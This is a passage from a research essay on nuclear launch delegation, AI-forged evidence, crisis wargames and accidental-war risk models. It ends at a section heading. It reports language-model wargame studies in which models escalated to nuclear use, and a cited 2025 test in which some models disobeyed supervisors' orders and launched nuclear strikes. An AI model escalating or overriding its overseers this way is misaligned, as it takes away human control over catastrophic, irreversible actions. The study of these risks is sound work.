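The wording of North Korea's law and constitution is public, but outsiders can only guess how a launch order would travel and whether any officer already has permission to fire. The most worrying part is the published condition for launch, which is an attack that puts the command system "in danger". A conventional raid or a cyberattack could meet that condition, even with Kim still alive. Perimeter, by contrast, needed signs of a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership. If North Korean officers applied the law literally, false evidence of a lesser attack could be enough for them to launch. North Korea is also not known to have satellites that detect missile launches, which would help it check such evidence.

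### Pakistan's short-range missiles

Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, in 2011. It is meant to deter or stop an Indian armoured advance. Pakistani officials say that the National Command Authority keeps central control of every nuclear weapon, including the Nasr.

Some analysts suspect that Pakistan would delegate launch authority in wartime because the launchers for its short-range missiles would have to be near the front, where Indian troops could overrun them or cut their communications. A commander might then have to use the missiles or lose them. 38 North describes a similar "hybrid" option for North Korea, in which the leader delegates authority over short-range weapons but keeps it over long-range ones. No public document shows that Pakistan has adopted this option.

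A forged report that India had destroyed the nuclear headquarters near Nur Khan airbase could lead Pakistan's forward units to launch if they had standing permission to fire in that case. They would have no such permission if the central command kept all launch authority.

### How false evidence could meet a launch condition

Consider a commander who may fire if an attack has occurred and the leadership is out of reach. A deception could lead to a launch in five stages, without anyone breaking into the launch system:

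1. In a crisis, forged intelligence convinces the leaders that someone is about to kill them, so they activate the advance authority.
2. Contact between the commander and the capital fails, whether through sabotage, an ordinary fault or the leaders' move to a shelter.
3. The commander looks for an explanation and finds fabricated reports that a strike has hit the capital and killed the leader.
4. The leader is alive but cannot correct the reports, because the links are down or because the commander suspects that any broadcast is a deepfake.
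5. The commander concludes that both conditions hold and gives an order that the crews accept as genuine.

Two conditions are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a given crisis the chance of a false loss of contact is 1 in 1,000, and so is the chance of a convincing false report of attack. If the two are independent, both happen together once in a million crises. If one loss of contact in ten also brings a convincing false report, because a saboteur arranges both or because rumours fill the silence, the figure becomes:

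1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

That is a hundred times higher. An accident is enough, since the 1961 failure cut off Strategic Air Command and made its officers suspect an attack.

If only the leader can authorize a launch, a commander who loses contact with the leader has no permission to launch, though false evidence can still mislead the leader. If authority passes to a successor when the leader dies, a false report of the death could leave two people giving orders and crews unsure whom to obey. This confusion might delay a launch, but it would also delay an order to stop one.

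### Checks that still work

Some safeguards lose much of their value once a leader has given authority away.

| Check | What it can prevent | Weakness under advance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Physical locks that need a code | Use by a crew or thief without the code | The authorised commander must be able to release the code |
| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | Both people may believe the same false report |
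| Separate confirmation of an attack | A launch based on one faulty or forged source | The attack may destroy the sensors, and lost contact may count as confirmation |
| Limits on targets | A local clash turning into strikes on the enemy's homeland | The limits may end if the commander thinks the homeland is under attack |
| Waiting period | A launch caused by a brief communications failure | Threatened weapons may be lost during the wait |
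| Recall | Bombers completing a mistaken attack | Crews cannot recall a missile |

Feaver and Geers explain why pre-delegation limits the protection that locks provide. Pre-delegation exists for the case in which every link to political leaders has failed, so the commander must already have everything needed to give a valid order. He can therefore also make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him.

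Separate confirmation is the most useful check against deception, especially if it requires physical evidence of a nuclear explosion from sensors that do not depend on the failed communications. Locks and two-person rules protect better against a rogue officer than against an honest one who has been misled. Under Eisenhower's instructions, the authority also lapsed as soon as contact with the president returned. The instructions required the Atlantic commander to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Neither provision would have helped after a missile launch.

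### When Feaver and Geers think delegation is justified

Feaver and Geers find the case for advance launch authority much stronger for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles the United States once kept to shoot down bombers. Commanders would have had only a short time to use them effectively. The missiles would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, so using one by mistake was less likely to provoke the Soviet Union than a strike on Soviet territory. But the policy endangered Canada, an ally, and Eisenhower agreed to it reluctantly.

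Feaver and Geers regard the risks of any nuclear pre-delegation as tolerable provided that commanders keep strictly to its terms and political leaders understand what they have authorised. Some commanders might not have complied. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. Eisenhower meant his authorisation for attacks that had already begun.

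Leaders must also decide how far down the chain of command to delegate launch authority. Suppose each commander has a 1% chance of being fooled in a crisis, independently of the others. With seven commanders, about the number who had this authority from Eisenhower's presidency to Gerald Ford's, the chance that at least one is fooled is about 7%. With 100, it is 63%. In practice, a single forgery might reach them all, making their mistakes less independent. The chance that at least one is fooled would then be lower, but several might fire at once.

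Feaver and Geers are more sceptical about delegating authority for cyberattacks, partly because victims often cannot tell who attacked them. They note that this mattered less for nuclear war, since "ballistic missiles have a return address". AI-enabled deception weakens that distinction, because a commander who has lost contact may have to infer both the attack and the attacker from reports that someone could have forged. Their argument relies heavily on the commander's integrity, but a commander with integrity could still act on a false report he believes.

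### Would automation make nuclear threats work?

Political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz studied a different reason to give up control. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a computer might be more convincing, since fear of the consequences would not stop a computer. They compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

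To test the idea, they asked British people to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system launches as soon as Russian early warning detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. All participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. They then estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack that would cross Putin's red line.

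| Participants | Higher perceived chance of nuclear use? | Less willing to cross the red line? | Higher perceived risk of an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes, strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear effect | Yes |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, support fell by about 9 points | No clear effect |

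The second study used milder wording, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The members of Parliament also read the milder wording, but each of them saw both versions. This made the comparison more sensitive with so few people, but it may also have made the purpose of the study obvious.

The results from Parliament only partly support the theory that automated threats work because they are more credible. Automation made members less willing to intervene, but it did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have found it easier to justify backing down from a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later summary for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say that automated threats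 were more credible but do not mention that this was true only of the public.

In the scenario, intelligence agencies also confirm that the system is on, which removes an important difficulty because a real government might suspect a bluff. Researchers could examine that doubt more directly with wargames, in which players decide for themselves whether to delegate. Even in the first study, between 42% and 47% of the public supported crossing the red line.

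Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation. In their scenario, the leader gains influence by making the launch hard to stop, but this also removes the human doubt that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. The machine may also be easier to deceive than an officer. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green noted in 2019 that deliberately altered data can make a neural network misidentify something with high confidence. Older systems that follow fixed rules do not have this weakness, but they often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee.

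### Delegation as a restraint

Advance authority can also make a leader less likely to fire on a false warning. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a 2009 Wired article in which two Soviet insiders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said that this was Perimeter's purpose, which Zheleznyakov described as "to cool down all these hotheads". Soviet leaders would not have to launch on an uncertain alarm if retaliation was guaranteed even after their deaths.

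The logic can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that a warning is real and q the chance that the country could still retaliate if its leader waited. Let V be the value the leader places on being able to retaliate, and C the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Firing at once looks better than waiting only if:

p × (1 − q) × V > (1 − p) × C

Suppose the leader gives V and C equal weight. If the chance of retaliating after a wait is 20%, firing immediately looks better once the warning is more than 56% likely to be real. If advance authority raises that chance to 95%, the threshold rises to 95%. In the earlier illustration, a sensor alarm and an easily faked video in a crisis made an attack 71% likely, so a leader would fire in the first case but wait in the second. Most leaders would presumably give far more weight to avoiding a mistaken war, which would raise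 both thresholds but not change the argument.

The insiders had a reason to describe their system favourably. The inequality also leaves out the risk that the delegated commander or machine makes a mistake. Delegation reduces the danger only if that new risk is smaller than the one it removes. This is most plausible if the launch condition requires proof of nuclear explosions, because the leader then has less reason to rush and forged evidence is unlikely to meet the condition. A condition that North Korean officers could meet while Kim was alive and no nuclear weapon had exploded offers much less of that benefit.

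## Crisis experiments with human players and language models

Some governments delegate launch authority in advance because they fear losing control over their nuclear weapons. Many theorists expect the same fear to make a government strike first, before an enemy can disable its forces. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested this idea in a wargame with 580 players. The few teams that used nuclear weapons all had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command. No team that had the fear but lacked such a weapon used nuclear weapons.

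### The Gray Region scenarios

Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State, and divided roles such as head of state and defence minister among themselves. Over about three hours, they faced two crises with Other State, an equally strong neighbour. Both countries had nuclear weapons.

In scenario 1, the milder of the two, Other State stirs up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people share Other State's ethnicity. Other State declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In scenario 2, Other State invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering using them first.

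The organisers randomly gave each team a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit was a way into Other State's nuclear command system (NC3). It would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew for how long. Teams with a vulnerability read that Other State had such an exploit against Our State's NC3 and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. The two handouts used almost the same words, so players had no more reason to trust one than the other.

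Each team wrote a plan and picked from sixteen actions, which included diplomacy, air strikes, cyberattacks, nuclear alert and nuclear attack. Players then filled in individual surveys about their reasons. Nobody played Other State, and every team started scenario 2 from the same position, whatever it had done in scenario 1. This made the teams easy to compare, but they never had to deal with an enemy's response to their actions.

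The organisers ran the game at eleven venues, including the US Naval War College, a nuclear weapons laboratory, several universities and an online platform. About 71% of the players were American, and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience. A session in Thailand followed a meeting of Indian and Pakistani experts, but its three teams played only scenario 1. The online players ranged from students to a former head of state.

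### Who used nuclear weapons

In scenario 1, most of the 115 teams relied on diplomacy and sanctions while preparing their defences. A third put nuclear forces on alert, 16% used a cyber exploit against Other State's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and none launched a nuclear attack. Of the 97 teams that played scenario 2, 81% went on nuclear alert and 9% used nuclear weapons. Conventional attacks became normal, and 85% of teams chose air strikes, but only 37% launched a counter-invasion.

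Schneider and colleagues report exploit use by 67 teams (69%) in scenario 2. Their breakdowns by location, gender and age each add up to 60 teams (62%), so the higher figure is probably an error. The table gives the results by condition.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used an exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
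| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30%, together with the "neither" teams | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30%, together with the "vulnerability only" teams | 0% |

Some teams without an exploit appear in the third column because they wrote one into their plans anyway.

About half of the teams had an exploit, including all nine that used nuclear weapons. If exploits made no difference, all nine would have had one only about once in 500 times (one half to the ninth power), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the link. But the gap between 21% and 11% amounts to two or three teams and may be due to chance.

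The alert figures for scenario 1 are also weak evidence. Roughly 22 of the 57 teams with an exploit went on alert, compared with 16 of the 58 without, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The venue may also have contributed to the gap, because 7 of the 12 teams in Argentina went on alert, an unusually high share, and 8 of those 12 happened to have an exploit.

The teams' written plans help explain why exploits led to nuclear use. In scenario 2, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign, an effort to disable or destroy the rival's nuclear forces, and 39 of them relied on a cyber exploit. Nineteen of those 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. These teams were willing to risk much more once they had a way to stop Other State from retaliating, at least for a while. Many players called the exploit less escalatory because it was covert. But a government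 whose nuclear command failed during an invasion would probably suspect an attack, as American officers did in 1961.

The handouts described the exploit and the vulnerability as equally uncertain, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability, which Schneider and colleagues call overconfidence. Some proposed patching the vulnerability, even though they had read that nobody knew where it was.

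### Why vulnerable teams held back

Among players whose team had only a cyber vulnerability, 60% in scenario 1 and 48% in scenario 2 said it had encouraged nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their weapons would work. One team wrote that it should avoid nuclear war because Other State could get into its command system but it could not get into Other State's. No team's plan gave fear of a cyber vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

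This is good evidence against the idea that such fear usually pushes leaders to fire at once, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect. Only a little over 20 teams faced scenario 2 with a vulnerability alone. None used nuclear weapons, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The players also had plenty of time, and no missiles were in flight in either scenario. In theories about striking first, the danger is greatest when a leader expects to lose the weapons within minutes.

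Only nine of 97 teams used nuclear weapons after an invasion and a nuclear threat. This restraint is more striking if knowing that nobody would die made the players more reckless than real leaders. One player described firing first as "a Rubicon we did not want to cross". Expertise made no obvious difference, as six of the 48 teams that included a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the other 49.

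### Delegation as an answer to hacking

A vulnerability in the command system did lead many teams to let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that an attack on the system could not prevent retaliation. These decisions create a danger that develops more slowly. Schneider and colleagues do not report how many teams made them or how the number varied between conditions.

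In scenario 1, one team with both an exploit and a vulnerability planned to authorise lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. A team with only a vulnerability planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Another wanted to remind Other State of its "dead hand orders". These teams wanted Other State to know their plans because they meant to deter an attack as well as survive one.

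An order that treats a cyberattack as grounds for nuclear retaliation has the same flaw as North Korea's 2022 law, because a commander could carry it out before any nuclear weapon had exploded. The players avoided using nuclear weapons themselves, but they made an accidental launch more likely. The game ended before any commander had to interpret the order, so it gives no estimate of how often commanders would misinterpret it.

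### From hacked systems to forged information

The cyber weapon in the game would have stopped a launch order from getting through. A forgery changes what leaders believe before they decide whether to give an order. The two attacks overlap only in part, so some of the game's results apply better to forgeries than others do.

The vulnerable teams showed restraint because they had read that their command system was compromised and worried that their own orders might fail. Leaders who suspect that someone is sending them forgeries might become cautious in the same way. But a successful forgery creates no such suspicion, so the game provides little evidence about how leaders would act if they were fooled without knowing it.

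The results for the exploit may be more relevant, although nobody in the game forged anything. A short handout saying that the enemy's weapons could be switched off made some teams much bolder. A false report that, say, sabotage had disabled the enemy's missiles could have a similar effect on a real cabinet. Most worries about forgeries concern false evidence that an attack is coming, but the game suggests that false good news could be dangerous too. The effect might be weaker outside the game, because wargame players usually assume that the organisers' briefings are true, while a real cabinet can send an intelligence report back for checking.

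Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, extends the argument to false data. The article is theoretical and reports no new experiment. Schneider argues that the danger depends on how a state arranges its networks. If many different sensors watch for missiles, corrupting one achieves little because readings from the others contradict it. But modern states send all their sensor data to a few processing centres, and false information there could mislead everyone who relies on those centres.

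Schneider concludes that the most dangerous cyberattacks exploit people's trust in data. She mentions deepfakes as one kind of false information that could enter a communications link. Even a small manipulation might make operators distrust everything they see, which she thinks could lead to accidental nuclear use if forces are on alert and junior commanders already have permission to launch.

Doubt made people careful in the 2023 game, which seems to conflict with this. The difference may be due to who is doubting. The players acted as a cabinet with an hour or more to talk, while Schneider's 2026 article is partly about operators who have to decide quickly whether an error on their screens is the start of an attack. She also notes that people have so far been "overly cautious" about nuclear false alarms, citing both the wargame and the Cold War record. The wargame contained no false alarm,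 so most of the evidence for that claim comes from the historical cases, in which crews could also rely on other, untampered sensors.

### Language models as national leaders

Human wargames are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the players with large language models. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five models. Eight AI "nations" responded to each other over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to war (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models date from the time of GPT-4.

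For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options described in words, which Payne scored on a scale hidden from the models. Complete surrender scored −95 and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. Nuclear signalling such as alerts started at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and threats of a strategic nuclear strike at 850. Occasionally a random "accident"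 replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the rival could not tell that it was unintended.

Payne reports that 95% of the games saw tactical nuclear use. That figure is probably too high because he counts every score of 450 or more, which would include a threat of a strategic strike (850) even if nobody fired anything. Claude, explaining why it chose to make that threat, described it as "staying below actual nuclear use". The 95% is better read as the share of games in which at least one side scored 450 or more.

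All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Rivals de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

The game's rules may have encouraged escalation. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated further, and a side won once it held enough. A model that showed restraint while its rival attacked would usually lose ground, as GPT-5.2 did. Real leaders also care about their cities, and territory doesn't measure what they would lose in a nuclear war.

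### Games with and without a deadline

Nine of Payne's games had no explicit deadline, though they stopped at 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline written into the scenario. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself, because that model was certain to win.

| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
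| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It reached the 450 mark in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Claude's median was around 850 with or without a deadline. All three all-out nuclear wars occurred in games with deadlines.

In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 made restrained moves for most of the match. Shortly before time ran out, it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it called "controlled", and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2's actions had been milder than its statements, but that record was a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 would do when it was about to lose.

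The design does not isolate the effect of time pressure, so the results don't establish that it makes nuclear use more likely. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Those with deadlines included a fight for a regime's survival and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike, and such stakes might raise the level of violence even without a time limit.

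The deadlines in Payne's games also differed from the time limit in a missile warning. A deadline set the point at which a loss became final, but it didn't give a model less time to think or check evidence, and the model went through the same steps on every turn. A leader whose missile silos are threatened also faces a final loss, but has little time to check the warning as well. The games offer evidence about the pressure of an approaching final loss, but they did not test the effect of having little time to check a warning.

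### Later tests of the models

Newer versions have since replaced all three of Payne's models, as he expected. He published the code and results, so others could repeat the tournament. No one seems to have rerun it yet with and without the deadline in otherwise identical scenarios, though several later studies test related questions.

The largest of these experiments is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a named country and could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

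Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, which seems to contradict Payne. Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one nuclear strike would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

A model that almost never recommends a nuclear strike in a single answer could still produce one in nearly half of all games. Payne's broad definition of nuclear use and his competitive rules may account for much of the remaining difference.

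Jensen and colleagues also isolated the effect of pressure better than Payne did, by adding sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. One said that the country's survival was at stake, and another raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together, the two sentences raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 4.2 percentage points. That is small compared with the change in Payne's games, but those games used deadlines, and the benchmark did not test time pressure. The country being advised had a larger effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

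The answers were also unstable. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is a serious problem for Payne's results because he ran only a handful of games for each combination of models and scenario, so some of the differences he found could change if he ran the same games again.

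The language of the instructions can also affect what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same fictional crisis and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Other studies have found aggression in newer models than those in Rivera's study. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 test of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

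Nobody has a good explanation yet for why AI players escalate. League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. They answer the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, with "We Don't Know". The cause might be the training data, the instructions, the rules of the game or a mixture of these.

### What these methods can reveal about leaders

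A wargame with people can show how a group argues and who gets their way. In the 580-player game, one player who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached". Nobody can overrule the leader in this way when one person, or one model, plays the role alone. Wargames also use players who resemble a president's advisers, though very few have held such a post. Their main limitation is small samples, since two years of work produced only 115 teams. The virtual-reality launch experiment better reproduced the stress of a 15-minute decision, but every player had the same deadline.

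Researchers can run thousands of games with language models, changing one sentence at a time. But the models have no fear of death, no career and no family in the target area, so their choices are evidence about human leaders only if people behave similarly in the same task. In the existing comparison, Lamparth and colleagues put experts and models through a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, according to Jensen and colleagues. Jensen's own benchmark includes no human answers for comparison. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examines how time horizons and communication affect AI players, but does not claim that they behave like human decision-makers.

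These simulations are more useful for studying what an AI adviser might recommend to a leader in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues found that models suggested nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. Such advice could influence a tired cabinet even if a person makes every decision. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) stresses that the benchmark's makers do not think AI should make nuclear decisions.

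Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would go further and bar any wargame that uses language models from informing policy unless its organisers can show that relying on it is safe, in a form outsiders can audit. One danger Matlin identifies is that a model may both choose a player's action and determine its outcome, so the model's biases enter the game twice. Matlin thinks the proper use of these games today is to expose failures in AI systems that influence decisions. That seems right for now, since a model's behaviour in a simulated crisis is at best a hypothesis about how a president would behave.

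### An experiment that separates the factors

None of these studies varied decision time, the reliability of communications and forged evidence independently. An experiment with human teams could do so within a single scenario.

Each team would play the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state and decide what to do when a sensor reports several missiles approaching. The organisers would randomly assign each team one version of each factor, which gives eight possible combinations.

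| Factor | Safer version | More dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Channel to the rival | A trained actor answers within two minutes | Nobody answers |
| Evidence | A news report unrelated to the alarm | A forged video that seems to show the launch |

Every team would get the same scenario text, stakes and sensor report, so a difference between teams with long and short deadlines could not come from differences in the story, as it might in Payne's games. The options should include waiting, because Weiner found that people are more likely to hold back when explicitly given that choice.

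The alarm would be false in most sessions but real in some, with the same mix of deadlines and channels in both. If every alarm were false, players could learn from earlier participants that doing nothing is always correct. Including real attacks would also show when caution is harmful, because a safeguard that makes teams ignore every warning would seem to work very well in an experiment with only false alarms.

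Nuclear use alone is too rare to be a good measure, so the main outcome could be the share of teams that order a nuclear strike, attack the rival's nuclear forces, or give launch authority to subordinates. Every few minutes, each player would privately estimate the probability that the attack is real. These estimates would show when the forgery changed players' minds and whether a call to the rival reversed that change.

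The most interesting question is whether the factors make each other worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teams in false-alarm sessions made dangerous choices at these rates:

| | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 10% | 15% |
| Forgery | 15% | 45% |

The forgery adds 5 percentage points when teams have an hour and 30 when they have 12 minutes. The 25-point difference is the interaction between forgery and short decision time. If the forgery had added 20 points at both deadlines, giving leaders more time would do little to counter it. Comparing the forgery's effect with and without a working hotline would show whether the hotline removes most of the harm.

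The main obstacle is the number of players needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one factor raises the rate of dangerous choices from 10% to 30%, the organisers would need about 124 teams, slightly more than Schneider and colleagues had. Detecting an interaction of 20 percentage points would take roughly four times as many, or about 500. With five people per team, the experiment would need 2,500 players, and each could take part only once because the forgery would no longer surprise them. The probability estimates can reveal an effect in a smaller sample because they contain more information than a yes-or-no choice.

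The organisers could first pilot the experiment on a language model. If small changes in wording affect its answers as much as the deadline does, the organisers should test those wordings on people before recruiting hundreds of teams.

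## Models that estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war

Risk models estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war by combining how often false warnings arrive, how often staff fail to catch them, and how often people fire in response. Experiments can measure only the last of these. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a detailed model for the United States and Russia in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. Their middle estimate was just under 1% a year, but the range was so wide that this figure is a poor guide to the actual danger. The model is more useful for comparing conditions, such as long and short decision times.

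It covers inadvertent war, in which a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. It leaves out rogue launches, weapons accidents and deliberate first strikes.

### How the fault tree works

A fault tree starts with a disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Engineers use the method for nuclear power plants. Where several failures must all happen, they multiply the probabilities. Where any one of several events would be enough, they add the rates. In this tree, a launch requires a false alarm serious enough to reach senior officers, a decision to take it to the president or the Russian equivalent, and an order to fire. In symbols:

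yearly rate = sum, over each type of false alarm, of (alarms per year × chance of each further failure)

chance of war within t years = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

The second line assumes that alarms arrive randomly at a steady average rate. When the rate is small, the chance of war in one year is almost equal to it.

Barrett and colleagues assume that a warning needs support from both satellites and radars in calm periods, but that one unresolved alarm from a single sensor can be enough in a crisis. Their *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* (2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of the American rules, under which NORAD gave satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight. Positive signs from any two justified high confidence in an attack, so forged intelligence that war was imminent could have replaced one sensor. In a crisis, NORAD was also prepared to treat an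 unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

Decision time enters through a short formula:

chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline = e^(−decision time ÷ average time to resolve an alarm)

The central estimate of the time needed to resolve an alarm is 3.5 minutes. If American officers suspect a missile from Russian territory, the central estimate of their decision time is about 20 minutes, and only 0.3% of false alarms would last longer than that. If they suspect a missile from a nearby submarine, they have about 3 minutes, and 40% of false alarms would last longer. For Russia, the central estimate of decision time in the submarine case is zero minutes.

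### Old data and large gaps

Most of the alarm data are American and date from 1977 to 1983. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia's rates are similar and that neither country's rates have changed much since. They take the frequency of crises from the cryptographer Martin Hellman, who counted the Cuban missile crisis as the one clear case in 50 years.

| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
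| Alarms from a single sensor | 43 to 255 a year | American records |
| Alarms that reached senior officers | Two a year in three of the seven years, none in the others | American records |
| US–Russia crises | Most likely one in 50 years, at most three | Hellman's count |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a leader fires on a false warning in a calm period | 33% on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
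| The same chance in a crisis | 50% on average | No cases |

The last two figures come from a statistical rule for events that have never happened. If leaders have faced n such warnings and never fired, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/3 for one warning and 1/2 for none. These figures reflect a lack of data more than they measure how leaders behave.

Barrett and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of values from the ranges and calculated the risk for each. They did this twice because analysts disagree about whether a leader would ever believe a warning in calm times.

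| Yearly risk of inadvertent war | Leaders might fire in calm or crisis | Leaders might fire only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Middle 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first column, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. The averages in the second column imply roughly one mistaken launch for every two or three crises. That rate seems too high, and it follows largely from the assumption that a leader in a crisis is as likely as not to fire. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably overestimates, but add that the model omits many possible failures, which would lower its estimates.

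They also tested two remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, or to 0.5% if only one did. The number of false alarms would stay the same, so this reduction again comes from having more time to decide. If both countries secretly took their forces off alert half the time, the median risk would fall to 0.5%.

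Hellman had put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year. The median matches his estimate, but this is weak confirmation because Barrett and colleagues used his crisis rate and estimated the risk from only one cause. In a later paper for RAND, an American research institute, Barrett used simple fault trees for three pathways and observed that the United States did not seem to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) covers nuclear war in general, not only inadvertent war.

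### A worked example with invented numbers

None of these models has a separate term for a hotline call that might correct a mistake or for an attacker who forges evidence. A simpler chain can include both, but all of its numbers are invented.

yearly risk = serious false signals per year × chance that staff do not dismiss one in time × chance that communication fails to correct it × chance that someone with authority fires

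In a year without an information attack:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0005

That is one war in 2,000 years on average. Now suppose an AI-enabled attack doubles the number of false signals, makes each one harder to dismiss and disrupts the channels that might correct it:

1 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.009

The risk is 18 times higher, although no single term has more than tripled. (It also equals the median in the 2013 model, which is a coincidence.)

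Launch authority given in advance could move the last term either way, as the table shows.

| Chance that someone with authority fires | Risk without an attack | Risk with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, if delegation lets the leader wait | 0.0002 | 0.0036 |
| 0.05, with no delegation | 0.0005 | 0.009 |
| 0.15, if commanders may fire after losing contact | 0.0015 | 0.027 |

### Why the terms are not independent

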